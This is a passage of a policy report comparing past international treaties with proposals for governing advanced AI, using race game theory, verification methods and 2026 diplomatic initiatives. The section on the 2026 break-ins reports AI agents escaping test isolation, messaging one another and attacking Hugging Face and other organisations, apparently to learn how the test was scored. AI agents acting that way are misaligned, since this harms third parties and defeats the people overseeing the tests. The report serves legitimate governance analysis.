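*Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), from a smaller project led by Edward Miles and Arild Underdal, examined why some treaties do better than others. It covered fourteen regimes, meaning sets of agreed rules and the bodies that run them. Twelve were environmental, and the other two dealt with nuclear proliferation and satellite communications. The team divided the regimes into parts and periods, which gave 37 usable cases. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compared the project's results with a second dataset.

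Researchers scored how badly states' interests conflicted, how well states understood the problem, and how much capacity the regime had to solve it. Capacity included the regime's institutions, the power of states that wanted action, and skilled leadership. The researchers compared each regime's results with what would have happened without it and with the best outcome cooperation could have achieved.

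| Conditions | Odds of a large improvement in behaviour | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible interests, good understanding, high capacity | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Conflicting interests, poor understanding, low capacity | 1 to 8 | 11% |

Conflicting interests did more damage when the problem was also poorly understood. The ozone negotiations fit this pattern only partly, because governments agreed to cut CFCs while scientists were still uncertain about what caused the ozone hole.

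These probabilities summarise a small set of past cases and are unreliable as forecasts for a new treaty. The researchers based their scores on case studies of how each regime had performed, so knowing the result could have influenced their view of its capacity. Coders for the two datasets also disagreed about which states had held the advantage in some of the regimes included in both. Breitmeier and colleagues' models predicted improvements within regimes fairly well but missed every decline.

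The second dataset covered 23 regimes and showed more favourable results. Experts judged that the regime had a large influence on states' behaviour in 52 of the 80 instances in which states met or exceeded the rules. Compliance was higher where rules were deeper and more detailed, which fits poorly with the theory that states comply mainly because they promise little. Neither enforcement nor management was clearly superior. The result differs from that of Hoffman's team, but so did the method, since this study relied on experts to judge causes and Hoffman's team combined statistical estimates.

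Another review, *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022), covered 147 articles from a specialist journal. It stressed credible leadership and implementation, and recommended using other methods as well as formal rules. Advice drawn from published articles can help identify possible causes, but it cannot show how much each contributed.

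### The limits of famous cases

This report compares five main cases on eight features that might explain their results, so many explanations could fit. People also remember the League and the Montreal Protocol because their results were extreme. Among any 100 treaties, the best and worst will differ in many ways, including some that had no effect on the outcome. Poirier and Hoffman put the number of international treaties at more than 250,000, most of them little known. Agreements that governments discussed but never concluded are even easier to overlook, although the obstacles that stopped them may have been the most important.

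The cases also influenced one another. The UN's founders tried to correct the League's mistakes, and climate negotiators borrowed from the ozone treaty. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist who studied the tanker rules, argues that qualitative case studies cannot convincingly establish which institutional arrangements work better. A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a narrow treaty can fail badly, and smallpox eradication shows that cooperation can succeed without penalties.

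Case histories also contain evidence about motives that large datasets usually lack. They record, for example, that Britain and France feared war with Italy, and that India demanded money before it joined the Montreal Protocol. Such evidence helps explain particular decisions, but it cannot show how often the same motives would be decisive elsewhere.

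## What kind of collective-action problem advanced AI is

In the earlier cases, the interests of the leading states and the cost of substitutes seemed to matter most in getting a serious treaty started. To apply this to AI, we first need to separate the problems people group together as "AI risk", because they correspond to different types of public good.

| Problem | Type of good | What decides the outcome |
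|---|---|---|
| Developers race to build more capable AI and neglect precautions | Mutual restraint | Whether everyone able to race holds back |
| Criminals or terrorists use AI to cause harm | Weakest link | The least careful supplier of a dangerous capability |
| Researchers look for ways to keep AI under control | Mostly single best effort | The best method that anyone finds and shares |
| Companies and governments need common tests and technical terms | Coordination | Whether enough of them choose the same standard |

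If nine developers refuse to help people make a biological weapon and a tenth is willing, anyone who wants that help will go to the tenth. Safety research is easier to supply because one rich country or company could pay for a method that every developer could copy. But the method protects people only if developers use it, and using it may slow them down.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in strategic situations, classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, or assurance game. It classifies races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas, a more controversial choice.

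### A race between two states

Suppose two states can each race to build much more powerful AI or hold back until they can do it safely. If both hold back, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 3. If one or both race, there is also a chance *q* of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 20, so each state's expected payoff falls by 20*q*. These numbers are illustrative.

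| | Payoff | If *q* = 0.1 | If *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Race alone | 10 − 20*q* | 8 | 2 |
| Hold back while the other races | −20*q* | −2 | −8 |
| Both race | 3 − 20*q* | 1 | −5 |

When the chance of disaster is 10%, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1, although each could have had 4 if neither had raced.

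At *q* = 0.4, racing against a cautious rival yields only 2, while mutual restraint yields 4, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back does the same. If it expects the rival to race, it races too, because racing then yields −5 and holding back yields −8. The game becomes this kind of assurance game once *q* passes 0.3, the point at which racing alone and mutual restraint both yield 4.

The two games need different institutions. At 10%, a treaty would have to impose a penalty of more than 4 on racing, and inspections without a penalty would achieve nothing. At 40%, a state gains by holding back if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will do the same, and inspections might give it that confidence. At 50%, that threshold falls to about 43%.

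The states also need to agree on how great the danger is. If one believes the risk is 10% and the other believes it is 40%, the first will race regardless, and the second, knowing this, will race as well. Evidence could therefore help cooperation as much as a new penalty, but only if it convinces both governments.

### What published models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar switch in a more general model of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first country to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*, but if either rushes, both lose *c*. If *x* is a cautious country's chance of beating one that rushes, rushing is worthwhile when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Suppose coming first is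 worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the cautious country has a 30% chance of winning. Rushing then brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 16 and an assurance game if it is above 16.

Repeated dealings may encourage cooperation less on AGI than on pollution, because in this model the game ends when someone builds AGI and nobody can punish the winner afterwards. Abraham and colleagues find cooperation easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Root (2026) suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that accumulating risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

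In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), accumulating risk can make mutual unsafe play worse than mutual safe play, even though the unsafe choice always gives a higher payoff in the current round. In each round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. Over the whole race, each player can expect 59 if both always play safe, or 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster if both always play unsafe. Mutual unsafe play is therefore worse once the risk of disaster over the whole race exceeds about 13%.

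*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of competing teams and their hostility affect the risk of disaster. Teams can make up for lower skill by taking fewer precautions. If skill and precautions matter equally, no team knows its own skill or its rivals', and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the hostility reduces the risk with two teams to zero.

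Knowing more about rivals can increase the risk. If the two hostile teams know each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that such information can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether states discover that they are far apart or nearly level. Inspectors would therefore do best to confirm that a rival is obeying the rules without revealing how advanced its technology is.

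*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state slightly behind the leader in a technology race can be especially dangerous. If hostility is high enough, that state cuts corners to overtake, whereas a state far behind gives up. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can backfire if states respond by using riskier versions of it. Safety research may therefore need to come with limits on how states use the results.

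*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant work. It assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if a state wins by racing. For equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, its formulas give the thresholds below. A threshold of 2 means a catastrophe would have to be at least twice as bad as a safe victory would be good.

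| Uncertainty about the technology | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Moderate | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The two-state example leaves out an outcome that can arise when the rivals are unequal: the leader may pause while the weaker state races to catch up. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely.

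*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also argues that the race is so dangerous that it is an assurance game. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the familiar argument that if one side does not build powerful AI, the other will. These disagreements are partly about how large the danger is compared with the prize, which game theory cannot determine.

### How AI compares with ozone

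In a forum thread started by Dlal, one commenter repeated the objection that ozone was an exceptionally easy problem. Another replied that the industry behind frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is concentrated, like CFC production was. The reply is largely right about chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that in 2023 TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated the manufacture of advanced logic chips. ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The United States already uses this concentration to restrict China's access to chips.

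A few American companies also make the strongest models, but others are not far behind. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general index. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Rules that bind only the leading developers may therefore just delay misuse until open-weight models catch up. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, whereas closing a CFC factory ends its output.

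AI developers also have no safer product that regulation would help them sell, whereas DuPont had one in the 1980s. The equivalent would be AI that is demonstrably safer and just as capable and profitable. Without it, a developer that slows down alone risks losing customers, though it might still favour rules that also bind its competitors, as American CFC producers did.

AI also differs from CFCs in its military value. Giving up CFCs did not weaken any country's defences, but governments expect AI to help with weapons, intelligence and cyber operations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that states can accept limits on powerful weapons, but many of them could rely on allies for protection instead.

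AI is changing faster than the chemical industry did. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it would grow 256-fold in four years, the longest interval the Montreal Protocol allows between scientific reviews. Developers are also learning to get the same results with less computing power, so a fixed limit on it gradually allows more dangerous models.

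Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons raise some of the same points. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found objections that AI has many civilian uses, is hard to detect and poses disputed risks. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even if the policy would not transfer. The ozone comparison is useful in this way because it suggests that an AI treaty could start with a few companies and countries, but would mostly lack the Montreal Protocol's commercial incentives.

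### Checking how developers train AI

Large AI training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Power records and infrared images can help inspectors find a data centre, but they cannot reliably show whether it is training AI or simulating the climate. Inspectors also have no equivalent of the air measurements that exposed illegal CFC-11 production in China.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task much as the IAEA did after it discovered Iraq's secret programme. Inspectors would have to check that a state's declared training is what it claims, and that it has no undeclared training elsewhere. Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence:

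| Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | States may not trust the supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Inspectors would probably need separate, trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblowers | Staff may be loyal to a government that cheats |
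| Interviews with staff | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the chip-based and device-based methods until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also gives them a central role. But the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that a government could weaken such programmes by tightly controlling its scientists.

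Ansari's review of 20 hardware mechanisms found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, for example, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Meters that count a chip's calculations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Chip-making may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get the meters into every chip.

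Developers could also split training across several places. The BLOOM language model took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, and a developer could in theory have disguised this as 58 separate runs of 10²² each. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, although it is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier models. Milton Mueller, cited by Ansari, argues that governing AI compute would require control over all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic.

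*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic between a group of AI computers and the outside world. This would provide evidence of what the computers did, but inspectors would still have to work out whether it was allowed. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require a state to switch off its chips if inspectors cannot be sure how they are being used. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than finding out what it is calculating, but the owner also loses the chip's harmless uses.

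Ansari argues that the systems need not make cheating impossible. It may be enough that tampering leaves traces, as it does with IAEA seals. That would suit an assurance game, in which states mainly need warning that a rival has started to race. How much warning they need depends on how quickly the rival could gain a decisive lead.

### The 2026 break-ins and the ozone hole

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in OpenAI's test had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR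 concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test awarded points.

Like the ozone hole, these break-ins made a theoretical danger observable. The science of ozone loss was also still unsettled at the time, according to IDOS's *World Ozone Day*. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the hole, so their reactions in the first few months after the break-ins are weak evidence of what they will eventually do.

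The evidence is harder to interpret than the ozone measurements. Scientists outside the chemical industry discovered the ozone hole and could measure it again every spring. AI companies control most of the records of what their systems did, although OpenAI let METR investigate. The break-ins also do not show that a more capable system would escape human control, and a sceptic can reasonably say that they revealed poor security during tests, which better containment would fix.

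The companies did change their behaviour. OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks in August, and Reuters reported in September that it had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests. But President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported that month.

The incidents may also make racing look more attractive. A system that can break into a well-defended company could be valuable to an intelligence agency. In the two-state example, suppose the break-ins convince both governments that the risk is 40%, but also raise the value of racing alone from 10 to 14. Racing alone would then bring 14 − 8 = 6, which is more than the 4 from mutual restraint. The states would remain in a prisoner's dilemma until they put the risk above 50%. The ozone hole, by contrast, did not make CFCs more useful.

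### If the danger is small

The two-state example assumes that both states do better if both hold back than if both race. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely and expects competition to bring medical and economic benefits sooner would reject that assumption. If racing together were worth 5 to each state and the risk were negligible, both would gain by racing, and a treaty to stop them would do harm. Each round of the 2026 experiment has this structure, which game theorists call deadlock.

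The American Enterprise Institute, which Roussel and colleagues quote, objects that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that binds both countries. The objection also depends on the assumption that coming first matters a great deal. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a country might gain by waiting and learning from the leader, which would weaken the case for racing even if the technology were safe.

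In Roussel and colleagues' model, moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes it easier for two states to sustain a pause instead of racing, because neither can be sure of winning the prize.

In all these models, the estimate of the danger is the weakest part. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% estimate on surveys of AI researchers, who have never observed the event they are asked to predict. Forecasts of ozone loss also varied widely before 1987, but scientists could test them against measurements of the atmosphere.

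## International bodies and treaty proposals for AI, judged by the cases

By December 2026, governments had created several forums on advanced AI and signed declarations, but they had not agreed on any limit on how powerful an AI system a company or state may build. A government could leave any of the arrangements in the table without breaking a treaty.

| Forum or agreement | Who takes part | What they have promised | Who checks | Cost of leaving |
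|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Regular reports on the evidence | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| UN Global Dialogue | Any UN member | Discussion only | Nobody | None |
| Norway–Finland call, 21 September 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission by November | Political support for testing, common standards and a possible new institution | Nobody | Embarrassment |
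| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two leading AI powers | To exchange views and open the channel | Each government watches the other | Possible damage to wider relations |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders two weeks later | To share test results and warnings | Independent evaluators, under a framework still to come | Embarrassment |
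| Bridgetown call, 23 November 2026 | The UN and Barbados issued it; other backers are unclear | Nothing yet | Nobody | None |

### Forums and declarations

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The panel summarises research without telling governments what to do. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels also only advise, but governments use their reports when voting on tighter limits. Governments have no equivalent AI limits to tighten. The United States voted against appointing the AI panel's first members.

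In September 2026, Norway and Finland began gathering support for a new institution. Leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission were the first to sign *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The organisers decided not to ask for a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb,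 hopes that Washington and Beijing will eventually join.

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought companies into the Paris Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarises its commitments, based on the French presidency's communiqué. Developers promise to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders test their models and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage, including across borders. The signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a shared repository, improve warnings about serious incidents and consider creating a mechanism for international cooperation.

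Only six governments signed at first (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), according to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but were not among the first signatories. The companies taking part included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the communiqué contained no timetable and no penalties. The signatures still have some value because a few companies control most of the information governments need, but a company that breaks its promise risks only bad publicity.

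Two weeks later, the UN and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres asking states to develop a global framework "within the next year". He told reporters afterwards that he was asking governments only to begin discussions. The framework would cover common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said it would not be a treaty or a regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to carry the idea forward. The Security Council had not yet chosen that successor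 at the start of the month.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China matter more than any of these declarations' signatories because their companies build the strongest models. At their September summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange would take place by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House gave no opening date for the channel, and InfoCom found no explanation of which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose.

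According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue's agenda included exchanges on testing advanced models before release, keeping them under human control and reporting serious incidents directly. He did not say whether the channel was working.

A working channel could be useful even if the two countries continue to race. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company's test and break into a Chinese power company. Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A prompt warning would help both governments, and neither would have to give up any technology to send one. The warning would be harder to believe if either country had previously used escaped agents as an excuse for a real attack.

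Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI and that AI should not take major military action on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account referred more generally to keeping AI under human control, and the White House had not yet published its own account when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reported on the meeting. Outsiders would also struggle to check such a promise, because a satellite photograph of a missile launcher cannot show whether a person or a computer decides when to fire.

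The Trump administration objects to international limits on AI partly because it expects them to hold back American industry. Vice President JD Vance made that argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain objected instead that the text lacked "practical clarity" and neglected national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

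Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that after Shenzhen, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards but added, "Whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes this places a high value on racing, which in the race model makes restraint harder to sustain.

The Chinese government says it supports international rules and objects to restrictions aimed at China. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against leaving the technology to a few countries and companies. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's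 foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules. The newspaper's report on Trump's remarks quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese economist who thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Trump acknowledged that China would develop its own chips if it could not buy American ones, so American control over the supply may be temporary.

### An inspectorate for AI

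Both organisers of the Norway–Finland call have compared their proposed institution to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a similar body within the UN. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the same comparison.

Such an agency would set standards for testing, check what developers declared and call governments together when a model could do something especially dangerous. It could start before a treaty exists. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they signed the NPT, and expanded its powers later.

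The comparison is weaker on whom to inspect. The NPT's inspections mainly cover states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the leaders in AI, since they are building the systems that cause concern. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would also have put the leading nuclear programmes under international control, and it failed. Inspecting only countries without frontier developers would be easier to agree on but would miss most of the danger.

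An agency that found a breach would also need someone to act on it, and in the Security Council the United States and China could each veto a response. The agency might still help if both countries want restraint and the main obstacle is distrust, and if engineers can solve the problems with verifying AI training.

### Using trade and markets as leverage

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed using trade restrictions to enforce safety standards. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, based on whether their governments regulate AI developers to an agreed standard. Members would refuse goods from uncertified countries if AI was part of the supply chain, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The model comes partly from aviation, where an international organisation audits national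 regulators. The United States also bars airlines from adding American routes if their home country fails a US safety review.

The ban on goods would run into the problem that made the Montreal Protocol's members give up on banning electronics made with CFCs. A car designed with the help of AI would look like any other. Chips are a better target because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Withholding chips may also benefit a state that wants to stay ahead, so the threat is believable. For the same reason, China might see certification as a pretext for keeping it behind, especially while the United States already restricts its access to chips.

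Macron would use market access more directly. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he argued that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition for selling in a market, according to RTTNews' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to be able to insist on a switch that cuts off a model in an emergency. This approach appeals to middle powers, countries that buy a lot of AI but do not build the strongest models, because they could start without American or Chinese permission.

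Countries with small markets would have to act together, through a common standard, to have much influence over AI developers. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer makes a profit of $100 million a year in one country and that the required tests would cost it $500 million a year. It would do better to leave that market. If twenty such countries demanded the same tests and accepted the same results, the developer would lose $2 billion a year by leaving all of them, so it would do the tests.

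If the developer leaves, the threat also harms the countries that made it, because their companies lose access to its models while competitors elsewhere keep using them. France would lose less than most because Mistral AI is French and might gain customers. By contrast, members of the Montreal Protocol gave up only a few imports that they were already replacing.

Rules on sales also do not cover models that a company or an army uses only internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a check at the point of sale would have come too late to prevent the attack. Buyers could demand safer testing as a condition of access, but they would need to know what happened inside the company.

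The EU already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on its market to assess them and report serious incidents. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, argues that governments should enforce such laws now, because a global treaty would take years and companies would carry on meanwhile. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or billion-dollar fines for companies would soon end irresponsible behaviour, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. National enforcement needs no treaty, but it depends most on the American government, which has the most influence over the leading companies.

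### A cap on training

The most detailed plan for a direct limit on AI training is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered some models that already existed, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that used about four times as much computing power as the upper limit allows.

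Governments would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. A hidden group just below the limit could therefore carry out small unapproved runs, but a banned run would take years.

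The cap would lose much of its effect if developers learned to achieve more with the same number of calculations. If the calculations needed for a given result fell by two-thirds every year, a training run at the limit could achieve after three years what now takes 27 times as many. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research and enforce this through measures such as interviews and whistleblowing. Prohibited research would be harder to find than a large training run, because a few researchers need much less space and electricity.

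The plan starts with the decisive states, the United States and China. They would form an executive council, which could add members later, and would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that failed, they could impose sanctions or disrupt dangerous projects themselves. They would have a reason to act if they believed a secret project anywhere threatened them. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The United States would also have to give up its lead, which the Trump administration says it wants to extend.

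### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a list of things AI must never do or be used for. More than 200 prominent people signed it. Suggested prohibitions include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without permission. None of the arrangements above contains such a list, though a written version of the Shenzhen understanding would come close to one of the suggested prohibitions.

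Governments would give up little by accepting some red lines. For example, neither Washington nor Beijing gains if software starts a nuclear war by mistake. Such red lines would be the easiest to agree on, but they might change little. A red line that stopped a valuable project would need inspections and penalties, because a state can secretly break even a clear ban, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons.

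The earlier cases suggest five questions for comparing the proposals. The answers are judgements about plans that nobody has tried.

| | Does it start with the decisive actors? | Can others see a breach? | Does enforcement pay the enforcer? | Does it help reluctant states? | Can members tighten it quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-style agency | Only if the US and China admit inspectors | At declared sites, with better tools | No | Possibly, with training and expertise | Standards, yes; new powers, slowly |
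| Certification with trade limits | It could start with large importers and chip makers | With chips, often; with goods made using AI, rarely | Partly, for states that want to keep a lead | Certified states keep access to chips | Yes, if the organisation can revise its standards |
| Market access | No, it starts with customers | For models on sale | Only where local developers gain | No | Yes, through national law |
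| Training cap | Yes | For large runs; much less for research | Yes, if secret projects threaten everyone | Yes, with security and access to AI | Yes, if the US and China agree |
| Red lines | Not necessarily | Only for some | No | It would need to only for costly prohibitions | Probably not by consensus |

### Deciding when a limit should end

Before accepting a limit on AI, governments would want to know how it could end. Finke (2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, including the NPT, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. None sets conditions under which members would consider its aim met and end the treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover a member that wants to leave before then.

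Finke considers a cap on computing power that NATO members and China adopt and later raise in steps. A fixed expiry date for the cap would be easy to check, but developers could stockpile what they need before then, and the danger might remain. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might disagree with it about, for example, how much weight to give unemployment compared with a rogue AI system. Governments could instead list technical problems that researchers must solve before the cap rises, as mathematicians have done with prize problems, but solving them might not make AI safe.

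Finke recommends starting with a fixed period and setting up a new organisation at the same time, which would specify the conditions for safe development after the period ends. This would let governments act before they know exactly what evidence to demand. Governments took a similar approach to ozone in 1987, when they agreed on initial cuts and regular reviews.

Much would depend on whether the cap lapsed or stayed in force if the organisation could not agree on conditions. If it lapsed, a state that wanted it gone could block agreement, and if it stayed, so could a state that wanted to keep its rivals behind. In a simpler version of this choice, the Montreal Protocol made its 50% cut automatic unless a large majority voted against it.

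Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke bases that figure on the shortest time taken to build a frontier data centre, about four months, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. The notice would give less protection if the leader left, because Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and China would be unlikely to close that gap in four. The League required two years' notice, but Japan and Germany still left, so the length of the notice probably matters less than what a state loses by leaving.

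### Arguments over binding limits

A limit on AI would also delay its benefits. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, took part in the Paris meeting and pointed to possible treatments for cancer and dementia. Suppose the world loses one unit of benefit from a year's delay and would lose 100 from a disaster. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. If the world would lose 1,000 units from a disaster, the threshold falls to a tenth of a point. Someone who fears AI may therefore still oppose a pause if researchers would learn little during it.

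Binding limits could also concentrate power. A treaty that lets two governments decide who may train a large model, and has their intelligence agencies search for chips, would give them great influence over everyone else. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more. They also accept that inspections could leak secrets and that investors would lose money. Guterres worries that power is already moving from governments to a small number of companies and people. A treaty should therefore be compared with a world in which those companies keep control, and it could be better or worse than that world depending on how governments used their new powers.

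Rules may come too early as well. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much computing power would produce a particularly dangerous model, so their thresholds could block harmless work and fail to catch dangerous models. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Different rules would let governments see what works, but developers might move to wherever the rules were weakest.

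The main argument for binding limits is that voluntary restraint tends to collapse when each developer fears losing to another. Before the Kyoto Protocol, countries' unilateral pledges to cut carbon dioxide emissions also achieved little. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of severe consequences if AI development does not slow, yet his company competes to build the most advanced systems. A company in that position may sincerely want a rule that also binds its rivals.

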